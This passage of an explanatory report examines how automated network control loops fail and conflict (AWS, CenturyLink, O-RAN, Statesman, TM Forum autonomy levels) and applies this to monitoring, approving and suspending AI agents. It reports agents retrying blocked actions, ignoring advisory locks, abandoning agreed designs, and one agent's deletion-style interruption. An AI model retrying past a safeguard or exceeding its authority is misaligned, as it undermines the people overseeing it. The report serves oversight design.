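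AWS's support website had a similar problem in October 2025. It moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the website did not bypass it and blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. Operators therefore need to test fallbacks against components that respond incorrectly, as well as components that don't respond.

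### A rule that cut off its own delivery

The CenturyLink outage of 30 August 2020 involved routers that automatically reconnected after losing a connection, but no shutdown mode. Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* reports that a customer had asked the company to block traffic from one address. Staff sent the rule to routers through Flowspec, an extension of BGP that distributes filtering rules almost instantly. But they entered wildcards instead of the single address, and the rule blocked BGP itself.

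The routers probably went through this loop. A router received a list of updates over BGP and worked through it until it reached the bad rule, which closed the router's BGP connections. Because a Flowspec rule lasts only as long as the connection that delivered it, the rule then disappeared. The router reconnected, received the same list and closed its connections again. Anyone who checked a router between rounds might not have found the bad rule.

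Prince observed that BGP updates across the internet rose from a normal 1.5–2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26 megabytes, and suggested that this load also made it hard for CenturyLink's engineers to log in. Other operators disconnected from CenturyLink to reduce the load, at least one of them at CenturyLink's request. Customers had limited success moving their traffic elsewhere because CenturyLink kept advertising routes they had withdrawn. The outage lasted about five hours.

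In a statement quoted in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet*, CenturyLink confirmed that a Flowspec rule prevented BGP connections and that engineers ended the problem by blocking the rule across the whole network, but it did not confirm the loop. In *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, a message to other network engineers, Lewis (2020) suggested that the company's own staff might not fully understand what had happened.

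### Rechecking an agent's action as it takes effect

A company that runs many AI agents will probably need software to approve their actions and suspend any agent that misbehaves. Such software could repeat the mistakes described above. An experiment with agents has examined one of these mistakes, relying on an old check.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 16 kinds of action on a database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In most tests, another program changed the data just before the action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, for example by withdrawing permission, and others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit record. The researchers ran 3,520 scripted tests of each method:

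| Method | Share of all tests with an unsafe result | Share of harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check before the action | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block if anything has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Check the safety conditions as part of the action | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was useless here because the researchers timed every change to come just after it, as happened with AWS's slow Enactor. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of actions with a separate check were unsafe, because the gap between check and action usually lasted less than a millisecond. An agent that checks a record and then spends ten minutes on other work before acting on it leaves a much longer gap.

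The researchers also replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models. With no check or a separate check, 39.3% of actions were unsafe. All three methods at the bottom of the table again had no unsafe results, but only when software tracked which version of the record the model had seen. When the check instead used the version number the model wrote down, 4.9% of results were unsafe, because models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

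Checking safety conditions catches a danger only if someone has listed a condition that covers it. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions left out, such as another job starting to use a file that the agent was about to delete, and the check missed all five. Blocking every action whose record had changed stopped three of them. This stricter method therefore gives some protection against dangers nobody listed, but it also causes many needless interruptions.

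*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) suggests a way to reduce those interruptions. Suppose an agent is about to pay a refund of 80 dollars. If a manager changes the agent's spending limit to 90 dollars, the payment can go ahead, but if the new limit is 50, software should block it. If only the customer's display name has changed, software can update the name and continue.

Permission can go out of date, as data can. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release. Someone then withdraws the release's only approval, but the files haven't changed, so a check on their version passes and the release goes out. The paper proposes that the service carrying out an action should confirm, when it does so, that a current approval covers exactly that action.

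### Suspending agents and starting them again

The argument for limiting how many agents a safeguard may suspend is based on an analogy with the AWS outage. Suppose 50 agents can each answer 1,000 customer messages a day, and customers send 35,000 a day. By the formula above, a monitor could suspend 15 agents without creating a backlog. If it flagged 40 in one morning, it should suspend at most 15 and call a person, because the monitor might be at fault.

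The analogy is imperfect because copies of an agent usually share one language model and one set of instructions, so 40 of them could go wrong together. A faulty agent can also do harm, whereas most broken servers just fail to respond. Above the limit, the monitor could let the remaining flagged agents draft replies but hold back payments and deletions until a person has investigated. If the agents might be causing serious, irreversible harm, protecting customers should take priority over keeping the service running.

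Designers of an agent's safe state therefore have to specify what keeps working without the agent. If a medical clinic suspends its booking agent, existing bookings should stay in place and urgent requests should go to reception. By analogy with Optus's 3G towers, the most dangerous arrangement may be a chat window that still accepts messages after the agent behind it has stopped. A patient who describes chest pain there may wait for an answer instead of calling an ambulance. The window should stop accepting messages and display a phone number.

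Companies also need to plan the restart. If the clinic's agent is off for six hours, it will return to a queue of old requests, some of which staff have already handled by phone. Software should release these gradually, put urgent ones first and check that each is still needed. AWS responded to its outage by building tests of how the lease system recovers and planning to limit incoming work according to queue length. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models, simulations and emulated services to find the conditions in which a service could get stuck. A company could use these methods to test its agents before it has to suspend them.

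Repeated attempts by the agents could make the backlog worse, and Zheng and colleagues provide some direct evidence about such attempts. They told models that software had blocked an action, in cases where trying again was never safe. The models tried again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy, but 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and were given the current value. A clear refusal can therefore reduce the number of repeated attempts a safeguard has to block, though the safeguard must still block the rest.

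## Several control loops acting on one network

Operators run many control loops at once, often from different teams or companies. These loops can cause problems together even when each follows its own rules correctly. For example, a safeguard that never removes more than three of ten servers can still cause an overload if other software switches off two more to save power. Zhang and colleagues observe that many loops cover only one part of the network and that people still reconcile the loops' competing goals.

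### Two functions that keep changing one setting

A handover moves a phone's connection from one cell to another. Suppose a phone in cell A moves to cell B when

B + O > A + 3

Here A and B are the signal strengths the phone measures, in decibels (dB), and O is the cell individual offset, which the operator can adjust. A phone in cell B returns to A when A > B + 3. The 3 dB margins keep phones from switching back and forth.

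One evening, cell A is overloaded and cell B is quiet. *From 4G to 5G* (2017) explains that load-balancing software can move users by changing the offset, O. The software raises O from 0 to 8 dB, so phones now move to B even if A's signal is almost 5 dB stronger. But they return to A if its signal is more than 3 dB stronger. Where A's signal is between 3 and 5 dB stronger, phones meet both conditions and keep switching. Others lose their connection because B's signal is too weak.

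A separate function, mobility robustness optimisation, is meant to keep handovers reliable. In commercial networks it runs as a loop that collects settings and performance data over a period, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025). In this example, the function detects the failed and repeated handovers and sets the offset back to 0. Phones then return to A and overload it again.

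| Time | Offset | Load on cell A | Bad handovers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 0 dB | 95% | Few | Load balancing raises the offset |
| 18:15 | 8 dB | 70% | Many | The handover function lowers it |
| 18:30 | 0 dB | 95% | Few | Load balancing raises it again |
| 18:45 | 8 dB | 70% | Many | The handover function lowers it again |

Neither function has a bug, and both have accurate measurements. An offset of 4 dB might work for both because it would move some phones to B without making any switch back and forth, but neither function searches for such a compromise.

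### Conflicts between applications in O-RAN

O-RAN is an architecture for the radio part of a mobile network. Its open interfaces let an operator install control applications from independent developers, called xApps, on shared equipment. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, explain the three types of conflict that the O-RAN specifications recognise:

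- In a direct conflict, two applications give the same setting different values, as with the offset above.
- In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that affect the same thing. For example, tilting an antenna and changing the offset both move the boundary at which phones change cells.
- In an implicit conflict, the connection is hard to see. One application may try to improve service for a group of users while another tries to reduce the number of handovers.

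Software can catch a direct conflict before it does harm by comparing each new command with those already in force. It can catch indirect conflicts in the same way if someone has listed which settings affect one another. Implicit conflicts show up only after performance has fallen. Adamczyk and Kliks propose counting how often performance falls after particular commands and reporting a conflict when the count passes a threshold. Users would have worse service until then, and the count might also flag an application only because it sends many commands.

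Even a direct conflict can stay hidden until conditions change. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, ran two applications that divided one cell's radio capacity between two slices. One gave more capacity to the priority slice when more phones used it, and the other always split capacity evenly. With one phone in each slice, both applications calculated 50%, so a test with only those two phones would have found no problem. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first application calculated 58% for that slice, while the second still calculated 50%. Both sent new commands every ten seconds, and in one run a phone's download speed repeatedly more than doubled and then fell back.

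Published counts of conflicts may reflect the design of the test. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) reports 147 direct and 49 indirect conflicts in 17 minutes on a test network with five phones. The setup made these conflicts certain, because one application guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to a phone in each of three slices, while another never allocated more than 39% to any slice. The three guarantees also added up to 120%. The log included 11 cases of oscillation, which changes in traffic could have caused without any conflict. The experiment shows that software can detect incompatible commands on real equipment, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use or how much they harm users.

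### What the remedies achieve

| Remedy | Use in the handover example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Software rejects load balancing's change whenever the two disagree | The same goal loses every time |
| Lock | Only the function that holds the lock can change the offset | The other may undo the change later |
| Time separation | The functions take turns and wait for each change to have its effect | Reactions are slower, and opposed goals still undo each other |
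| Joint optimisation | Software chooses one offset for both goals | It needs a reliable model of how the offset affects each goal |
| Suppression or rollback | Software restores the old offset after handovers start to fail | Users suffer first |

Giving one application priority is the easiest remedy to test. Sultana and colleagues compared ten runs with priority to ten without it. Priority reduced the variation in download speeds by 78% and changed the average speed little. The network became stable because the application that split capacity evenly was always overridden. The experiment tested only a direct conflict in one cell.

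Adamczyk and Kliks simulated load balancing and the handover function on 19 base stations with 380 users. Giving priority to the handover function reduced handovers by over 7%, but more calls failed to connect because busy cells could not shed users. Giving priority to load balancing reduced these blocked calls by over 7%, but caused more handovers and more lost connections. The operator therefore has to decide whether blocked calls matter more than extra handovers and lost connections.

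Joint optimisation doesn't avoid that decision. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a method that chooses the value that satisfies the most applications. Suppose three applications need a cell's power to be at least 40 watts, at most 43 watts and at most 38 watts. Any value from 40 to 43 satisfies the first two, and any value up to 38 satisfies the last two, so counting satisfied applications doesn't show which one protects something important.

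When two control loops conflict, it may sometimes be better to wait before intervening. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, simulated an application that raised a cell's power to improve coverage and another that lowered it to save energy. Their software predicts the weakest signal half a second ahead and uses past errors to calculate a margin, here about 3.4 dB. If the predicted signal is above the required minimum by more than this margin, the software lets both commands through. If it is below the minimum by more than the margin, the software intervenes. Otherwise it holds back the power cut for up to two half-second cycles.

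| Method | Average throughput (megabits per second) | Decisions made with the signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority for coverage | 76.8 | 78.5% |
| Intervene, wait or allow | 80.2 | 58.2% |

Wadud and colleagues report 30% fewer interventions than with fixed priority, but they don't count postponed power cuts. The reduction is only about 5% if those count as interventions. The signal was also too weak most of the time under every method, so the better figures don't mean the network worked well.

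Belter and Głąbowski report that existing O-RAN systems mostly handle conflicts with fixed rules, which may block an action or restore old settings after performance has fallen.

### Statesman merges proposals before anything changes

*A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes Statesman, which Microsoft deployed in ten Azure datacentres. In one example, two switches, A and B, connect racks of servers to the rest of a datacentre. One application tries to shut down switch A because the switch is corrupting packets, while another tries to take B out of service for a software upgrade. Either action is safe on its own, but together they cut off all the servers in those racks.

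With Statesman, applications can't change the network directly. The service works in repeated rounds:

1. Monitors record the observed state, which is how the network is now.
2. Each application reads the observed state and writes a proposed state containing only the values it would change.
3. A checker drops changes that are no longer possible and compares the rest with the target state, which contains the changes it has already accepted.
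4. The checker works out what the network would look like with the new proposal included. If this satisfies the invariants, it adds the proposal to the target state. Otherwise it rejects the proposal and gives the reason.
5. An updater sends commands to make the network match the target state.

If the checker accepts the shutdown of A first, it will reject the upgrade of B, and the upgrade application can try again when A returns.

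The checker also uses a model of which settings depend on others. For example, traffic can't use a path through a switch during that switch's software upgrade. The checker can therefore find a conflict between a routing change and an upgrade even though they change different values.

Statesman enforced two invariants. Every rack had to stay physically connected to the other racks and to the outside, and 99% of pairs of racks had to keep at least half their normal capacity. In one recorded case, an application was upgrading the four switches that served each group of racks, normally two at a time. Another application shut down a faulty link in the fourth group, which reduced capacity there to 75%. Statesman then slowed the upgrades in that group enough to keep capacity at 50% or more, without either application needing information about the other.

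Two applications may still propose different values for the same setting. Inside datacentres, Statesman accepted the newer value, which worked well because such clashes were rare. Between datacentres, it used locks with two levels of priority. The upgrade application took a high-priority lock on a router, so the traffic application could no longer get a lock and moved traffic elsewhere. The upgrade began once the router carried no traffic.

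A round of Statesman's checks took between 0.5 and 7.6 seconds in most datacentres, and Sun and colleagues advise that applications work on a scale of minutes. Statesman would therefore be too slow for many xApps, which may have to act within a second. The paper shows Statesman preventing specific conflicts, but doesn't compare outage numbers with and without it.

In another case, engineers bypassed Statesman by taking an upgraded switch out of use and resetting it to its factory software by hand. When the switch returned, Statesman detected that it no longer matched the target state and upgraded it again. Sun and colleagues count this as a successful recovery. But if the engineers had gone back to old software because the new version was faulty, Statesman would have undone their repair unless they had also changed the target state.

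### Recording the assumptions behind each decision

Statesman applies the same invariants to every proposal. The scheme that Belter and Głąbowski proposed in September 2026, which stores each approval with its assumptions, would add conditions specific to each decision. They write a decision as d = (a, α, δ), where a is the action, α is its assumptions and δ is what it depends on, such as shared equipment. The decision is valid at time t if:

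Valid(d, t) = (State(t) ⊨ α) ∧ (Dependencies(t) ≈ δ)

The first part requires the network's current state to satisfy the assumptions. The second requires the dependencies to have stayed within acceptable limits, which someone has to define.

In their main example, an energy controller obtains approval to switch off a carrier, a block of radio frequencies that a mast uses, on the assumption that traffic will stay low and that no other controller needs the carrier. Before the switch-off, a second controller predicts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity, which invalidates the approval. Software between the controllers and the network can respond in several ways:

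- modify the action, for instance by reducing the carrier's power instead of switching it off
- delay it until the surge has passed
- reject it
- roll it back, if the carrier is already off

The choice depends on how important each controller's task is, how urgent and reversible the action is, and how much harm the conflict could cause. If the software runs out of time, it rejects the lower-priority action. If a loop must finish within 100 milliseconds and a controller needs 60 to decide and 20 to apply its decision, only 20 remain for all these checks.

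The number of pairs of controllers that could conflict also grows quickly. N controllers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 controllers form 45 and 100 form 4,950. Belter and Głąbowski suggest using a dependency map to check only controllers that share something. Checking pairs could still miss conflicts among three or more controllers. Suppose a mast needs two of its four carriers and three controllers each switch off a different one. Any two of these actions are safe together, but all three leave only one carrier. To catch this, software has to test the combined result, as Statesman does.

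The proposal is still an untested architecture with an initial formal model, and it leaves open what to do when two conflicting controllers are equally important.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents already work on the same code at the same time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu and Karthik, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that agents wrote. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same project. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 716 such pairs and found that 167 (23%) had text conflicts. The sample deliberately included extra pairs from different kinds of agent, so 23% isn't an estimate of the general rate.

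Changes can also fit together as text but fail when the program runs. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of coding agents separate requests for the same program. In one example, an agent writes a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Agents usually passed the tests for their own request. These are the success rates for both requests together with Claude Opus 4.8:

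| Type of task | One agent with both requests | Two agents, unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| The changes must work together | 86% | 57% |
| Both requests need incompatible edits to the same code | 62% | 16% |

In *CooperBench*, Khatua and Zhu (2026) found that pairs of agents succeeded 30% less often on average than one agent doing both tasks. Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. The researchers chose tasks on which simple merging fails, so ordinary pairs of tasks would go wrong less often. Still, the results are direct evidence that checking each agent's work separately does not ensure that the combined result is correct.

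A shared record may help agents more than conversation does. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) simulated 32 agents choosing from a common pool of tasks. Without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated a task that was already finished. Locks reduced this only to 64%, because they stopped two agents from doing a task at the same time but not one after the other. When agents could also see which tasks were finished, repetition fell to zero. These agents were simple programs that always followed the rules, so language models would probably do worse. With real agents, a lock would stop two of them from handling a complaint at once, but the second could still issue another refund an hour later.

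Suppose two agents manage a company's cloud account. One asks to delete an old backup to save money, after confirming that the database works. The other asks to replace the database, after confirming that the backup exists. A reviewer who saw either request alone might reasonably approve it, but if both are approved and the replacement fails, the data is lost. A service like Statesman could compare the two proposals and enforce the invariant that every database has a recent backup. It could also record that the replacement depends on the backup and hold the deletion until the replacement has finished. The case for such a service rests mainly on an analogy with networks.

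The service helps only if every action passes through it. Adamczyk and Kliks likewise require O-RAN's controller to send all commands from applications through the component that looks for conflicts. Sarkar's locks are only advisory, so an agent can ignore them. A company could prevent that by giving the passwords for its cloud account to the service and not to the agents. People and older programs may still make changes directly, so the service also has to keep measuring the account's state instead of relying on its own record. It also can't check agreements that agents make in messages it doesn't receive.

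Some conflicts involve no shared setting that software could compare. If a sales agent emails a customer to promise a discount and a billing agent then invoices the full price, both actions may be valid according to every company database. Software could catch the contradiction only if the sales agent had to record the promise before sending it.

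## Deciding how much a system may do without approval

Telecom operators decide how much a control loop may change their networks. They usually describe this permission with TM Forum's scale, which runs from Level 0, where people do nearly everything, to Level 5, where software does.

### What moves to software at each level

*Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 study by the IBM Institute for Business Value with TM Forum, gives the definitions summarised below. The right-hand column applies them to an invented case in which a mobile cell beside a stadium becomes overloaded on match days.

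| Level | What the software does | At the stadium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helps people monitor the network | An engineer sees the overload and changes the settings by hand |
| 1 | Carries out one repetitive subtask, set up in advance | The engineer starts a script that changes the settings |
| 2 | Runs a closed loop for particular equipment under fixed rules | When load passes 80%, a rule moves some phones to the next cell |
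| 3 | Adapts to changing conditions in certain parts of the network, under policies that people can reprogram | Software works out how many phones to move as the crowd grows, and an engineer oversees it |
| 4 | Predicts problems and decides what to do, across several parts of the network | Software expects the crowd and changes radio and backhaul settings before kick-off |
| 5 | Runs closed loops for every service and every part of the network | Software also sets the goal for the crowd's service, here and everywhere else |

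Telecoms Tech News (2026) explains that TM Forum scores five things at each level: awareness of what is happening, analysis of the cause, the decision, its execution, and the intent. At Level 4, software handles the first four and shares the intent with people. At Level 5, it sets its own intents. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 probably matters most for supervision, because that is where the software starts making the decision. At Level 3, machines help people decide but still rely on human oversight, according to a TM Forum report that Nokia hosts.

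The scale also has an applicability row, which operators' announcements often leave out. It reads "select scenarios" for Level 4 and "all scenarios" for Level 5. A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. An operator can therefore reach Level 4 in one scenario while people still run the network mostly by hand.

Australia's NBN Co, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, received the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026. It covers service assurance for one service on NBN's fixed wireless network, which connects homes by radio. In some weather the atmosphere bends radio signals and makes the service worse. According to Ericsson, an AI agent predicts this, finds the cause, applies a fix and rolls it back if necessary, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News suggests asking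 what falls outside the standard flow, how often that happens and who is on duty when it does.

### How operators get their scores

An operator chooses a scenario and scores it with TM Forum's evaluation tool. Most of these scores are self-assessments. Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* draws on 45 self-assessments from 2024 to 2026, none from North America. It also counts more than 40 validated assessments that operators have made public, mostly in Asia.

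A company can score differently on different kinds of work. China Mobile and the Thai operator AIS each have validated scores of 4.0 for saving energy in the radio network and 3.6 for keeping the core network stable. NBN scored 4.0 because the validation confirmed the highest option in all eight capability areas.

A validation is better evidence than a self-assessment, although TM Forum itself considers the tool too subjective. But an operator deciding whether to remove an approval step also needs the system's error rate, which a capability score doesn't measure. Two systems could both score 4.0 because each can diagnose and repair a fault, even if one chooses the wrong repair ten times as often.

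### Why the 2026 adoption figures seem to disagree

In March 2026, TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* reported that operators were increasingly declaring and validating Level 4. By June, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. Also in March, GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, found that more than two thirds of operators were still at Level 2 or below. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*, GSMA Intelligence said a small group had demonstrated Level 4 in proofs of concept in 2025.

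Most of the difference exists because TM Forum's validations count scenarios, while GSMA Intelligence counts whole operators. Suppose an operator divides its work into 40 scenarios, two at Level 4 and 38 at Level 2. It can truthfully announce two Level 4 validations, but its average is (2 × 4 + 38 × 2) ÷ 40, or 2.1, so a survey would record it as a Level 2 company.

TM Forum's results for whole companies are much the same as GSMA Intelligence's. Fierce Network reports that in TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, only 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall. The figure was 19% the year before. IBM's study found 22% at Level 3 and 6% at Level 4. On all three counts, roughly 70% to 80% of operators are at Level 2 or below.

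The unit doesn't explain everything, though. Fierce Network also cites a study by the consultancy Accenture that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, while IBM's study found an average level of 1.9. If 79% of IBM's companies had been at Level 0 or 1, the average could not have exceeded 1.84, even with all the others at Level 5. The two studies must have covered different companies or measured the levels differently.

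Forecasts vary too. TM Forum says 81% of operators aim for Level 4 or above by 2030, but in Accenture's study only 22% expected to reach it by then. Some of the difference arises because operators may aim for a level they don't expect to reach in time.

A low overall level can be a reasonable choice. Roberto Kung, an executive at the French operator Orange, told IBM's researchers that his company chooses the right level for each part of the network and that forcing Level 4 everywhere makes no sense. According to the study, many parts stay at Level 3 because the extra return from Level 4 doesn't justify overcoming gaps in data or regulatory limits.

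### Five axes instead of one ladder

In their August 2026 survey of network automation, Zhang and colleagues object to rating systems on a single scale. A system can become much better at understanding a network without becoming any safer to put in charge of it, and one number can't show this. They propose scoring five properties separately. The table gives the lowest and highest level of each property, and the scores they gave three systems in use.

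| Axis | Lowest step | Highest step | BiAn | Confucius | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | 0: fixed reactions to events | 3: plans that compare alternatives | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Adaptability | 0: changes only when people reconfigure it | 3: updates itself continuously | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 0: raw measurements | 3: also documents, past incidents and the limits of its own models | 3 | 3 | 2 |
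| Control delegation | 0: people choose and approve every substantive action | 4: governs itself within a declared scope | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Interface | 0: commands to individual devices | 3: conversation and explanation | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When something fails in Alibaba Cloud's network, BiAn's language-model agents analyse the monitoring data, score the devices that might be responsible and produce a ranked list with explanations. Engineers then decide what to do. A wrong ranking wastes their time and may mislead them, but it changes nothing in the network.

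Confucius, which Meta uses, can act on an engineer's request by turning it into a workflow built from existing procedures and tools. It verifies and validates the workflow before any step that may change the network. Its developers report two years of operation with more than 60 applications. It scores 2 for control delegation, which means it handles routine tasks within set limits and passes unusual or risky ones to people.

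B4 is Google's private network between data centres, where a controller decides which paths traffic takes. The controller scores lower than BiAn on three of the five axes, yet only the controller may act. This makes sense because it solves a well-defined optimisation problem whose answer software can check against explicit limits. BiAn's task, finding the cause of an unfamiliar failure, requires more knowledge and leaves more room for error. It is hard to say which system should be higher on a single ladder.

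Zhang and colleagues describe these scores as approximate, and other people might score the same systems differently. TM Forum's scoring of one scenario at a time also addresses part of the objection, since an operator no longer has to average the scores for its energy-saving software and its fault diagnosis. But a scenario's score could still hide a weakness, for example if the system plans well but uses an out-of-date map of the network.

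### Matching authority to what anyone can check

Zhang and colleagues' rule is that a system's authority should match what it can infer, what it can verify and what it is authorised to execute. Suppose an agent investigates slow video calls and correctly infers that a router has the wrong queue setting. It can measure the delay before and after a change, and the operator has authorised it to change queue settings, so it can go ahead. If it instead correctly infers that another company's network is losing packets, it can't change anything there or confirm a repair, so it should report the problem to an engineer.

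A bad repair may go unnoticed if the operator authorises more than anyone can verify, but if it authorises much less, engineers spend their day approving changes that software could have checked. Neither better diagnosis nor a good rollback system justifies more authority on its own. Zhang and colleagues note that rollback and escalation limit the risk but can't make up for a system that has too little information about the network.

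They conclude that the evidence so far doesn't support giving language-model agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. They set four requirements for using such agents:

- Whatever proposes a change must be separate from whatever has the power to apply it.
- Proposals must take a form that software can check against policies and invariants.
- The operator must be able to release the change in a controlled way, monitor it and recover.
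- Records must link each request to its evidence, the checks, the action and the outcome.

They also want the justification rechecked after an agent's model, instructions or tools change. If an update makes a system worse, the system should drop to a lower level of autonomy until someone corrects and revalidates it.

### What operators ask for before agents act

In August 2026, the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), a group led by mobile operators, set out its members' conditions in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III*. NGMN asks that every agent keep the same identity throughout its life, so that its history stays attached to it. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires. It should receive them just before the task, with a timer that ends them, and keep none afterwards.

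NGMN wants software to check requests before they reach the policy engine, and to check commands again before they reach the network, because a model may invent a command. It also wants proposed actions tested in a digital twin. Operators would first run a system capable of Level 4 under human supervision, as if it were at Level 3, and reduce the supervision as trust grows.

Each agent would have a trust score based on measures such as the accuracy of its decisions and the success rate of its changes. An agent with a good score would get more responsibility. NGMN also warns that an agent that learns while in use may change its own behaviour and no longer pass a certification it once passed.

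Using a single trust score could repeat Rogers's mistake of treating success at one kind of change as evidence about another, so a separate score for each kind of action would be safer. There is also no agreed way yet to calculate a trust score. NGMN's list of gaps in current standards includes common performance indicators, certification, rules for promoting agents, and how engineers receive escalations and override decisions.

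These conditions are requirements, and there is little evidence of how many operators meet them. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, two leaders of the project say agent identity and narrow permissions are essential once several agents work in a live network, but not in a trial with one agent. They also say NGMN can't tell how far operators have introduced agent identities.

They also raise a practical problem with budgets. When a programmer uses up the month's allowance of AI processing, the company can tell them to stop. If an agent responsible for service assurance uses up its allowance, live services may suffer. The operator would have withdrawn the agent's authority by accident, without planning who takes over.

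Daws (2026), in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, reports that TM Forum similarly urges operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions as the agents move into production. At its June conference, TM Forum also showed a proof of concept in which agents act only within controlled boundaries, with audit records and human oversight. According to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*, TM Forum and Accenture plan a certificate for companies' AI governance. Such a certificate might show that a company has sound procedures, but it wouldn't establish that a particular agent does its job well.

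Suppliers' claims go further than operators' practice. Ericsson describes NBN's system as working without people in the standard flow. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had stopped having people review exceptions. Evidence of financial benefit is also weak. In IBM's study, executives at companies at Levels 3 and 4 estimated a 19% return on their investment in autonomous networks, compared with 13% for the rest. These figures are self-reported, and IBM sells services for automating networks.

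Orange's plan is more cautious. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange vice-president Philippe Ensarguet describes agents that would first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries and eventually coordinate work across the network. Orange would have to earn trust and show business value at each step, and the plan has not yet produced results.

### Outage reports as evidence

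In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did or that it stayed within its limits. Operators can check this in their own company's logs. To learn from failures at other companies, they need outage reports, which telecom regulators have long required.

In the United States, FCC rules generally require a report when an outage lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user minutes, the equivalent of 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. Most types of provider must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering such an outage, send an initial report within three days and a final one within 30 days. Separate triggers apply to outages that affect emergency call centres and certain other facilities.

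The FCC treats these reports as confidential by default, so the public learns most from the few outages that authorities investigate openly, such as those at AT&T, Rogers and Optus. Such investigations can show which part of a system's authority was excessive. After their outages, Rogers replaced its risk-rating algorithm and AWS switched off the software that had deleted DynamoDB's addresses, but neither company had to shut down its other automation.

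Totals across many companies also help in setting approval rules. In the EU's figures for 2024, which nobody could have calculated from one operator's records, faulty software changes accounted for a much larger share of lost user hours than of incidents. This suggests that software changes need stricter approval than the number of incidents alone would indicate.

But outage reports miss some important failures. An outage that affects ten million people for 20 minutes adds up to 200 million user minutes, yet it doesn't meet the FCC's general reporting threshold because it is too short. Near misses don't appear either. Google's limits contained the bug in its modelling software, so there was no outage to report, but Google still had good reason to reconsider what that software could trigger. Reports also count only failures, so to calculate how often a system fails, an operator needs its own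 count of how often the system acted.

### How this compares with duties to report AI incidents

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text says such a component protects the physical infrastructure, or people and property, but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Software that routes network traffic therefore probably falls outside this category, even though a mistake in it could cut off millions of people. An agent that keeps emergency calls working is harder to classify.

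Most of the Act's duties for these high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. On either timetable, a useful collection of incident reports is very unlikely to exist yet.

The table compares the main duties. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers telecom and cloud companies whether or not they use AI. The California law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most capable models.

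| Rule | What must be reported | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FCC outage rules | Outages above a set size and length | 2 hours for most providers |
| NIS2 | Incidents that severely disrupt a service or cause considerable damage | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days in general, 2 days for infrastructure |
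| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The FCC's rules require an operator to report a large enough loss of service whatever caused it, so the operator doesn't first have to establish whether software was at fault. Whether the AI rules in the table require a report mostly depends on severe harm, the type of AI system, or both. If an agent deleted a retailer's order database and the company restored it the next day, probably none of them would require a report. The public learned of the interruption involving Amazon's agent Kiro from a newspaper's unnamed sources.

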